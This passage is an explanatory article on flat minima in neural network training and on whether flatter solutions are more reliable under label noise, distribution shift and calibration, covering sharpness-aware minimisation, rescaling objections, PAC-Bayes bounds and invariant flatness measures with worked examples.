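# Flat minima and the reliability of learned models under label noise and distribution shift

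## What are flat minima, label noise, distribution shift and calibration?

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the training loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, the same change raises the loss a lot. Since the 1990s, some researchers have argued that networks at flat minima do better on data they have not seen. Later work extended the argument to two harder situations: training data with wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data.

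### Loss, minima and curvature

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, often millions of them. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on the training examples and close to zero when it does well. If $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$ with weights $w$, the training loss is the average over all $n$ examples:

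$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w)$$

The loss landscape is this function, pictured as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface by computing the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and stepping the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes little compute and is a little noisy.

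A network with a single weight is enough to show what curvature does. Suppose

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(w - w^*)^2$$

The minimum is at $w^*$, and the second derivative of the loss there is $a$. Moving the weight $\delta$ away from the minimum raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}a\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is 0.005 when $a = 1$ and 0.12 when $a = 24$. Both valleys have the same training loss at the bottom, so that loss doesn't show which one the network is in.

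With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian $H$. Near a minimum, a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, and the worst change of length $\rho$ raises it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$, the top eigenvalue of $H$, is the curvature in the steepest direction and corresponds to $a$ above. The values 1 and 24 are realistic. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) measured a $\lambda_{\max}$ of about 24 for an image classifier trained in the ordinary way and 1.0 for the same classifier trained with a flatness-seeking method.

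Sharpness has no single definition. It can be measured by $\lambda_{\max}$ or by the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the solution. A sharp minimum is also not steep in every direction. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) sampled the loss around their sharp solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

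### Wrong labels

Label noise means that some training examples carry the wrong label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sorts it by what the error depends on. In symmetric noise, errors are random, so with a noise rate of 40% and ten classes, an example keeps its true label with probability 0.6 and takes each of the nine wrong ones with probability of about 0.044. In asymmetric noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others, so a truck is more likely to be labeled a car than a frog. In instance-dependent noise, the error also depends on the example itself, as when annotators mislabel a blurred scan but label clear ones correctly. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), this last kind is closest to real annotation mistakes and the hardest to model. Random errors are much easier to produce, and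 Foret and colleagues used them, corrupting between 20% and 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and leaving the test labels clean.

Large networks can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, which is called interpolation. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) describe how this usually happens. The correctly labelled majority dominates the gradient early in training, so the network learns those examples first. As their loss shrinks, the mislabelled examples begin to dominate the gradient and the network starts to fit them too. Test accuracy therefore peaks partway through training and then drops.

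Early stopping tries to catch that peak by ending training before the network has fitted all its data, usually at the best score on held-out validation data. This is a problem for any explanation based on flat minima, because the early-stopped network is not at a minimum, and its training loss would fall much further if training continued. Results about early-stopped accuracy therefore describe a different network from results about the final solution.

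### Data unlike the training set

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the correct label $y$ for each input $x$ stays the same. In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input can have a different correct label. No property of the training loss can protect a model against an arbitrary concept shift, because the training data contain no information about the new labels.

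Experiments mostly use shifts defined by their cause. The simplest is corruption of the inputs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, measures a model's average performance on damage chosen without reference to that model. Adversarial robustness instead measures performance under the worst small change that an attacker can design against a particular model.

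New domains are a second cause of distribution shift. For example, other hospitals may adopt a tumour detector trained on slides from a few sites, or a wildlife project may install new cameras. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this domain generalisation, and the test domains in their benchmark never appear in training.

Sometimes all the groups appear in training and only their proportions change, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. Models are then usually scored by their accuracy on the worst group. Koh and colleagues' classifier of land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. A model can fail by learning a shortcut that works for the common groups. In an example from *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), a classifier learns that cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and then fails on a cow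 on sand.

Models that handle one kind of shift may fail under another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that coped with image corruptions still failed when the dataset changed. Their WILDS benchmark includes only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in accuracy, and they list several real shifts that caused none. A benchmark built this way can test methods fairly, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often shift does harm.

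### Confidence and calibration

For each input a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is negative whenever the model is wrong. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the training label $y$, even if that label is wrong.

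Suppose a network assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to three classes, and the first class is correct. The softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits leaves the prediction unchanged, but raises the confidence to 0.87 and the margin to 2, and lowers the loss to 0.14. A network that already classifies its training examples correctly can therefore keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its logits. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, offered this as a reason why high-capacity networks become overconfident.

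A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, find the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

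Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

An ECE of 0.05 doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. A low ECE also doesn't imply high accuracy. On ten equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same class with confidence 0.1 has an ECE of zero but is right only 10% of the time. Finally, a model is calibrated only with respect to a particular data distribution. Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct miscalibration, divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Guo and colleagues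 assume that these data come from the same distribution as the test set, which is not true under distribution shift.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer network was far more confident than accurate on CIFAR-100 (the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10), while a small network of 1990s design was well calibrated. This pattern no longer holds for large models in general. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and concluded that architecture strongly affects calibration.

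### From flat minima to sharpness-aware minimisation

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced flat minima in a 1995 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and developed the idea two years later. *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and the network computes almost the same function. Their argument was based on description length. Weights in such a region need only low precision, so they take fewer bits to write down, and simpler descriptions should generalise better. Their first experiment already included label noise. It had 200 training points, with 5% of the data mislabelled and some further noise in the inputs, so no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks under ordinary training learned the outliers and ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that floor,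 while ten trained with the flatness-seeking algorithm ended within 0.25 points of it. The algorithm also pruned its networks to a single useful hidden unit, so a tiny problem like this can't separate the effect of flatness from that of simplicity.

Interest in flat minima revived with Keskar and colleagues' work on batch size. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches holding a tenth of the training set. In most cases the two batch sizes fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks did worse on test data, by up to about five points. The large-batch networks also reached much sharper minima. On one CIFAR-10 network, a measure of how much the loss rises within a small box around the solution was 8.7 for small batches and 925 for large ones. Keskar and colleagues blamed the sharpness for the accuracy gap. Their appendix weakens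 that explanation, because large-batch networks trained with aggressive data augmentation roughly caught up in accuracy while remaining sharp. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) disputed the cause. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) summarises that line of work as finding that the gap came from too few weight updates and closed when the number of updates was adjusted. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) criticised the sharpness measures themselves, because a reparameterisation can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

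The dispute did not stop people from trying to train for flatness directly. Keskar and colleagues had already written down the natural objective, which is to minimise the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, and had set it aside as too expensive to solve. Foret and colleagues made it cheap and called the method sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM):

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

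Each SAM update has two steps. The first approximates the worst nearby point by going a distance $\rho$ straight uphill, and the second computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w + \hat\epsilon)$$

This requires two gradient computations per update instead of one. To first order, the result is ordinary gradient descent on $L(w) + \rho\|\nabla L(w)\|_2$. In a steep valley, the gradient is large even a short distance from the minimum, so the added term is larger there.

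In practice both gradients come from a batch, and the size of the group that shares a perturbation turns out to matter a lot. 1-SAM is the extreme case, with a separate perturbation for each example:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell_i(w + \hat\epsilon_i), \qquad \hat\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(w)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(w)\|_2}$$

where $b$ is the batch size. Ordinary SAM looks for one direction that hurts the whole batch, and 1-SAM looks for the direction that hurts each example most. The per-example demand is stricter, since the worst case of an average can never exceed the average of the worst cases. It is slower too, because the perturbations no longer share a single computation. (Some papers use "1-SAM" for SAM with a batch of one, as Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, warn.)

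The version of SAM closest to its original objective, which uses one perturbation for the whole training set, hardly improves test accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) compared it on CIFAR images with random perturbations and with one worst-case perturbation per 128 examples, and only the last gave a substantial gain. Luo and colleagues trace the effect to an implicit penalty on how much the gradients of individual examples disagree, which grows as fewer examples share a perturbation. Near a minimum, this is roughly a penalty on total curvature, which would still support a version of the claim that flatter minima generalize better. Even so, SAM's success is weaker evidence for the original objective than it looks.

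Foret and colleagues moved from ordinary test accuracy to reliability by analogy. They reasoned that because SAM looks for weights that tolerate perturbation, and wrong labels perturb the loss landscape, SAM might also tolerate wrong labels. Their experiments then showed large gains under label noise. The same reasoning applies to distribution shift, since new data also change the loss surface somewhat. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM lowers calibration error, including on corrupted images, though they also call the link between flatness and generalisation disputed.

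There are three claims to test. Flat solutions are supposed to keep their accuracy on clean test data when part of the training set is mislabelled, hold up better than sharp solutions under distribution shift, and be less confident when they are likely to be wrong. Much of the evidence for all three comes from networks trained with SAM. That evidence does not necessarily apply to flat solutions in general, because SAM training may stop well short of any minimum, ordinary training can also reach flat solutions, and a network may be well calibrated because of its architecture.

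## Why might flatter solutions be more reliable, and can flatness be measured soundly?

Three arguments link flatness to good performance on new data. The description-length and PAC-Bayes arguments concern ordinary generalisation, where new data come from the same source as the training set, and apply to label noise and distribution shift only by extension. The displacement argument addresses changed data directly but is the weakest of the three.

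### Description length

Suppose a weight $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, and storing it with an error of $\delta$ raises the training loss by $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$. If the loss may rise by at most 0.005 and the curvature $h$ is 1, the error can be as large as 0.1. Ten grid points then cover the range, so storing the weight takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. If $h$ is 100, the error can be at most 0.01, which requires 100 grid points and 6.6 bits.

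Fewer bits help because short descriptions are scarce. Only $2^b$ strings of $b$ bits exist, so it is unlikely that one of the few networks with a short description fits a large training set by luck. For a code fixed before anyone sees the data, a standard theorem limits how far the error rate on new data can exceed the training error rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess is at most

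$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a 5,000-bit description keeps the gap below 0.19. For a network with a million weights at 3.3 bits each, the bound is well above 1 and guarantees nothing. The argument therefore works only if most directions in weight space are so flat that they add almost no bits to the description.

The argument also has a gap, because the bits describe the weights, whereas generalisation is a property of the function the weights compute. Two weight settings can compute the same function but need different precision.

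### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a randomised network, one that adds random noise $\nu$ to its trained weights $w$ before it predicts. The cost term in the bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of these noisy weights lies from a prior distribution fixed before training. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, used Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a zero-centred Gaussian prior of the same variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

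$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_{\text{new}}(w+\nu)] \le L(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(w+\nu)] - L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new data. Small noise keeps the expected sharpness low but inflates the last term, and a flat solution can afford more noise. Near a minimum, the expected sharpness is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose $n = 50{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 10$, and allow an expected sharpness of 0.05. With a trace of 1, $\sigma^2$ can be 0.1 and the last term is 0.14. With a trace of 100, $\sigma^2$ has to shrink to 0.001 and the last term grows to 1.27. The bound is for losses between 0 and 1, so the sharper solution has no guarantee.

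This is the most rigorous of the three arguments, but it proves less than people often take from it. It is an upper bound, so a sharp solution with a useless guarantee may still do well. It also covers the noisy network. To get from there to the trained one, Foret and colleagues assume that random weight noise does not lower the expected loss on new data, which they expect to hold at the end of training but not at every setting of the weights. Finally, the new data have to come from the same distribution as the training data. If 40% of the training labels are random, the bound limits the loss against equally random labels. (Bounds for shifted data need an extra term for the size of the shift.)

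The norm of the weights, $\|w\|_2$, matters as much as sharpness, and Neyshabur and colleagues argue that sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation. They measured the worst loss in a small box around the weights of networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels. They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a growing number of randomly labelled ones. Every network reached zero training error, and test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness tracked that rise poorly, but at any fixed level of expected sharpness, the networks that generalised worse had larger norms.

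### The displaced landscape

Keskar and colleagues illustrated their explanation of the batch-size gap with a sketch in which the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly. For a single weight with loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac12 h\theta^2$, if new data move the minimum by 0.1, the loss at the trained weight, $\theta = 0$, rises by 0.005 when $h = 1$ and by 0.5 when $h = 100$.

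The argument that flatter solutions are more reliable implicitly assumes that a change in the data shifts the minimum a small distance in weight space, and that this distance is the same for flat and sharp solutions. Neither assumption is guaranteed. For example, suppose a linear model predicts $\theta x$, where $x$ is a length, and its loss on one example is half the squared error. The curvature is $x^2$, which is 1 if the length is recorded as 1 centimetre and 100 if it is recorded as 10 millimetres. If new data raise the target by 0.1, the minimum moves by 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The loss at the old solution rises by 0.005 in both cases, even though one minimum is 100 times sharper.

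The ranking can even reverse. Suppose the new data add a slope of 1 to both landscapes. The flat minimum ($h = 1$) then moves by 1 and the sharp one ($h = 100$) by 0.01, so the loss at the old weights is 0.5 above the new minimum in the flat landscape and only 0.005 above it in the sharp one. The displacement argument requires the new data to add a slope a hundred times larger at the sharp solution than at the flat one. That may be true of some networks and shifts, but the sketch assumes it.

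### The rescaling objection

In the example with centimetres and millimetres, curvature changed with the units. Laurent Dinh and colleagues, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, found that rescaling a network's weights can change curvature in the same way. Most of their results concern networks built on the rectifier, $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one layer's weights can be multiplied by a positive number and the next layer's divided by it without changing the function.

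The smallest example has two weights, $f(x) = v\cdot\mathrm{relu}(ux)$, and one training point, $x = 1$ with target $y = 1$. For positive $u$ the loss is $\tfrac12(uv - 1)^2$, which is zero wherever $uv = 1$. At such a point the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & uv \\ uv & u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and $u^2 + v^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same output for every input, yet $\lambda_{\max}$ is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. The worst loss in a neighbourhood, the quantity that SAM targets, is no safer. Within a distance of 0.1 of $(1, 1)$ the loss reaches about 0.01. Within the same distance of $(10, 0.1)$ it reaches about 0.5, because a step of 0.1 is enough to switch $v$ off completely.

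Dinh and colleagues prove in general that, for any minimum of a rectifier network with a non-zero Hessian, there is another that computes the same function with an arbitrarily large $\lambda_{\max}$. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region also fails as a measure of flatness, because it is infinite for every minimum of these networks. They also point out that, for any network, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates for the weights reshapes the loss landscape without changing the functions, so flatness is meaningful only relative to a stated choice of coordinates.

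One reply is that training rarely stays at the sharp, rescaled versions of a network. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is unstable around a minimum where $\lambda_{\max} > 2/\eta$. At $\eta = 0.05$ the limit is 40, so a network at $(1, 1)$ settles, while at $(10, 0.1)$ any small error grows. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes the same effect in full-sized networks. Rescaling keeps the function, but the large gradients it creates can move SGD to a different function. This helps explain why plain $\lambda_{\max}$ can track test accuracy among networks trained in similar ways, but it doesn't make $\lambda_{\max}$ reliable for comparing networks with different architectures, learning rates or optimisers.

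### Measures that ignore rescaling

The other reply is to account for rescaling in the measure itself. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the smallest Hessian trace over all rescalings of the layers. In the two-weight network the trace is $u^2 + v^2$, and its smallest value under rescaling is 2 for both weight settings.

Relative flatness comes with more theory. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, split a network into features $\phi(x)$ and a weight matrix $w$ that multiplies them, and use the identity

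$$(w + wA)\,\phi(x) = w\,\bigl(\phi(x) + A\phi(x)\bigr)$$

Changing the weights by $wA$ has exactly the same effect as changing the features by $A\phi(x)$. For one kind of data change, this supplies the premise that the displacement argument lacks. If new inputs have features close to those of some training example, tolerance to weight changes really does become tolerance to new data, as long as the correct label stays the same nearby. The measure that follows is

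$$\kappa(w) = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle \,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

where $w_s$ is a row of the matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, small values mean flat. At a local minimum, random feature changes of relative size $\delta$ raise the loss by about $\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\kappa$ on average, where $m$ is the number of features. In the two-weight network, $\kappa$ for the output layer is $v^2 u^2 = 1$ at both weight settings.

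The conditions are demanding. Every input must have exactly one correct label, labels must be roughly constant around each training example in feature space, and the training set must represent the distribution well. In Petzka and colleagues' synthetic data, the correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened as the classes moved closer together and disappeared once labels were no longer locally constant. Their full bound also shrinks slowly, in proportion to $n^{-2/(4+m)}$. With $m = 84$ features and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, that factor is 0.78, and quadrupling the data reduces it only to 0.76. They present the bound as a worst case and expect practical gaps to be much smaller.

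The Fisher–Rao norm comes from information geometry, which treats a model as a probability distribution. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define it through the average squared change in loss when all the weights scale up together. For rectifier networks with $d$ hidden layers and no bias terms, they prove that

$$\|w\|_{\mathrm{fr}}^2 = (d+1)^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\langle \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x)},\, f(x) \right\rangle^2\right]$$

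The right-hand side contains only the network's outputs and the loss, so two weight settings that compute the same function always have the same norm. The norm is linked to flatness because, if the labels follow the model's own predicted distribution, its square equals the expected value of $w^\top H w$, which is the curvature along the weight vector times the vector's squared length. In the two-weight network, this expected value is 4 at both settings.

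| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ | 2 | about 100 | Not rescaling of any kind |
| Minimum sharpness | 2 | 2 | Rescaling between layers |
| Relative flatness, output layer | 1 | 1 | Rescaling between layers; also between single neurons, after a step that normalises the features |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared | 4 | 4 | Any change of weights that keeps the function, in rectifier networks without biases |

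An invariant measure is well defined but may still be uninformative. The Fisher–Rao formula, computed on the training labels with squared loss, gives zero for any network that fits every label exactly, even when the labels are wrong, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is then zero. Petzka and colleagues compared measures on 110 minima of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap, and the Fisher–Rao norm correlated least, even less than the plain Hessian trace and the weight norm.

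### A proxy that depends on how the weights are written

Exact relative flatness is expensive to compute, so people have used an upper bound for the last layer instead. For one example with features $h$, class-weight matrix $W$ and predicted probabilities $p$, the bound is

$$B = \|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|_2^2\,\bigl(1 - \|p\|_2^2\bigr)$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that this reintroduces the problem which relative flatness had solved. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ raises all the logits equally, and the softmax function cancels the change. Take a single feature equal to 1 and class weights of 2, 1 and 0, which give the same logits as the earlier softmax example. The exact measure is 0.42 and the proxy is 2.4. Class weights of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities and the same exact measure,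 but the proxy is 179. Subtracting the mean row first, which gives weights of 1, 0 and −1, brings it down to 0.98, the lowest value it can take for this function.

Earlier work had used the proxy for two purposes, and Opazo finds a separate fault in each. One was to certify that a small change to the input cannot raise the loss beyond a limit. Opazo's counterexample has three training points at $x = 1$, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. At the best fit, the model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the slopes of the three losses average to zero although none of them is zero. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows. This failure, which does not involve rescaling, arises because a minimum of the average loss need not be a minimum for any single example, and it isn't one when labels conflict.

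Another group had added the proxy to the training loss to test whether flatness causes generalisation in *grokking*, where a network memorises its training set long before it generalises. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with identical predictions, shifted one member of each pair so that its proxy was 100 times larger, and gave both the same single training step. With the raw proxy, the predictions diverged in all 45 pairs. With the mean row removed, they stayed the same almost to numerical precision. The factor of 100 is deliberately extreme. In ordinary image classifiers, the raw proxy started only 10 to 12% above its lowest value, and the gap narrowed during training, but the common convention of fixing one class's weights at zero doubles the proxy on average. Even with the mean row removed, the proxy was more than 100 times the exact measure in the models trained on modular arithmetic. In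 longer CIFAR-10 runs, the raw proxy kept test accuracy 10.6 points lower until Opazo removed it, but it remains unclear from these runs whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

### Sharp minima that generalise

Dinh and colleagues created their sharp solutions artificially by rescaling, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found sharp solutions that generalise well without it. They compared networks trained on different amounts of data. From each solution, they moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, until the training loss passed 0.1, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding basin. They measured the loss for every solution on the same small training set. On 60 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a network trained on those 60 digits sat in a much larger basin than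 one trained on all 60,000. The first classified about 68% of test digits correctly and the second about 98%.

The volume estimate is open to doubt because random directions can miss narrow walls in the loss and the true volume is infinite. But simpler measures, such as the average and shortest distances one can move before the loss rises, gave the same ordering for the digits. The result contradicts the idea that, among solutions that fit the same data, the flattest is the best. It is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, which only implies that sharp solutions have weak guarantees.

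Fan and colleagues also found that when they added training examples a network had not seen, its basin usually shrank rapidly, and the loss at the trained weights themselves often exceeded the threshold. This happened to both large and small basins, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new data shift the loss landscape slightly without changing its shape.

Within a single training set, flatness tracked test accuracy better. Smaller batches and SAM both led to larger basins and somewhat higher test accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank basins more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, and the effect was noticeable with as little as 3% extra data. So most of the sharp minima that training can reach seem to generalize badly, and those that generalize well appear mainly when more correct data are available. Grokking is again an exception, because in Fan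 and colleagues' modular-arithmetic networks the basin shrank steadily while test accuracy rose.

### Which claims survive

Rescaling can make the PAC-Bayes guarantee looser, but the guarantee remains valid. For the two-weight network, the product of $\|w\|_2^2$ and the trace, which controls the bound, is 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 10,000 at $(10, 0.1)$, so the second setting gets a much looser guarantee for the same function. But the bound holds for all weight settings at once, so anyone with the second setting can rescale it to the first before applying the bound.

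The claim that training for flatness improves accuracy also still holds, because it is about a training method, and a penalty can help in training even when the quantity it penalises is a poor guide to the finished network. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction with weight decay, which penalises large weights and often helps, even though the size of the weights is an unreliable measure of a model's complexity.

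Raw curvature values are not a sound guide to reliability, especially across architectures. Invariant measures are better, but how they are used matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues scaled each weight's perturbation by the weight's size and paired sharpness with a measure of complexity. They then counted how often a model that was lower on both had the larger generalisation gap. For one image classifier, with the weight norm as the complexity measure, infinitesimal curvature got 49.5% of these comparisons wrong, about the same as chance. Measuring the rise in loss over a large perturbation instead cut this to 3.4%. Replacing the weight norm with the size of the network's logits gave more stable results across settings. For a wide residual network without normalisation layers, however, all 16 of their pairings had error rates of at least 27%.

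SAM solutions can also look flatter or sharper depending on the measure. Foret and colleagues measured a lower $\lambda_{\max}$ after SAM training, and Fan and colleagues measured larger basins, but rescaling changes $\lambda_{\max}$ and can change basin volume too. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which are designed to be unaffected by rescaling. They found that models trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation were often sharper than plain ones while generalising better. Flatter solutions had smaller generalisation gaps among their unregularised networks, but this relationship disappeared among those trained with augmentation and SAM. One difficulty is that many of these measures can fall just because a network becomes more confident.

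The theory offers little guidance on mislabelled training data. The relative-flatness theorems require every input to have a single correct label, and the PAC-Bayes bound applies only to new data with the same proportion of wrong labels. Whether flat solutions cope better with wrong labels therefore has to be tested experimentally.

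## What does fitting wrong labels do to a model's accuracy?

To judge whether wrong labels harm flat solutions less, we first need to know how much wrong labels reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. The reduction depends on whether the network fits those labels and on how closely the test data resemble the training data.

### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in an image dataset with a random one. SGD with unchanged settings still fitted the training set perfectly, although nothing in the images could predict the labels. When they corrupted only some of the labels in CIFAR-10, test error rose with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) similarly reports that an 18-layer network gets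 close to 100% training accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 labels, while its accuracy on clean test images falls as the noise rises.

This result was hard to reconcile with classical learning theory, which explained good test accuracy by the simplicity of the set of functions a method can learn. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a method limited to simple functions should have a high training error on random labels, and these networks had almost none. When all the networks being compared fit their training labels exactly, training error can't distinguish those that will be accurate on new data from those that won't.

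### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by their test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest value any classifier could reach, catastrophic if it ends at the level of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between.

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, a perfect classifier exists, and someone flips 20% of the training labels at random. The error then depends on whether the test labels are clean or carry the same noise:

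| Type of overfitting | Error on clean test labels | Error on equally noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0% | 20% |
| Tempered | between 0% and 50%, typically about 20% for networks | between 20% and 50%, typically about 32% |
| Catastrophic | 50% | 50% |

The error on noisy test labels is 32% because a prediction disagrees with the label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2$. With ten classes, the catastrophic error would be 90%.

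The "typically about 20%" figure comes from experiments. Mallinar and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles, flipped various shares of the labels, and trained a wide residual network until it fit every training label. More noise gave more test error, and the error levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Across their classification tasks, the error on correctly labelled test data approached the share of training labels that had been flipped. Even when every input had the same true label, a small network that fit all its training labels failed to learn that label from slightly noisy data. They note that their datasets were of moderate size at most.

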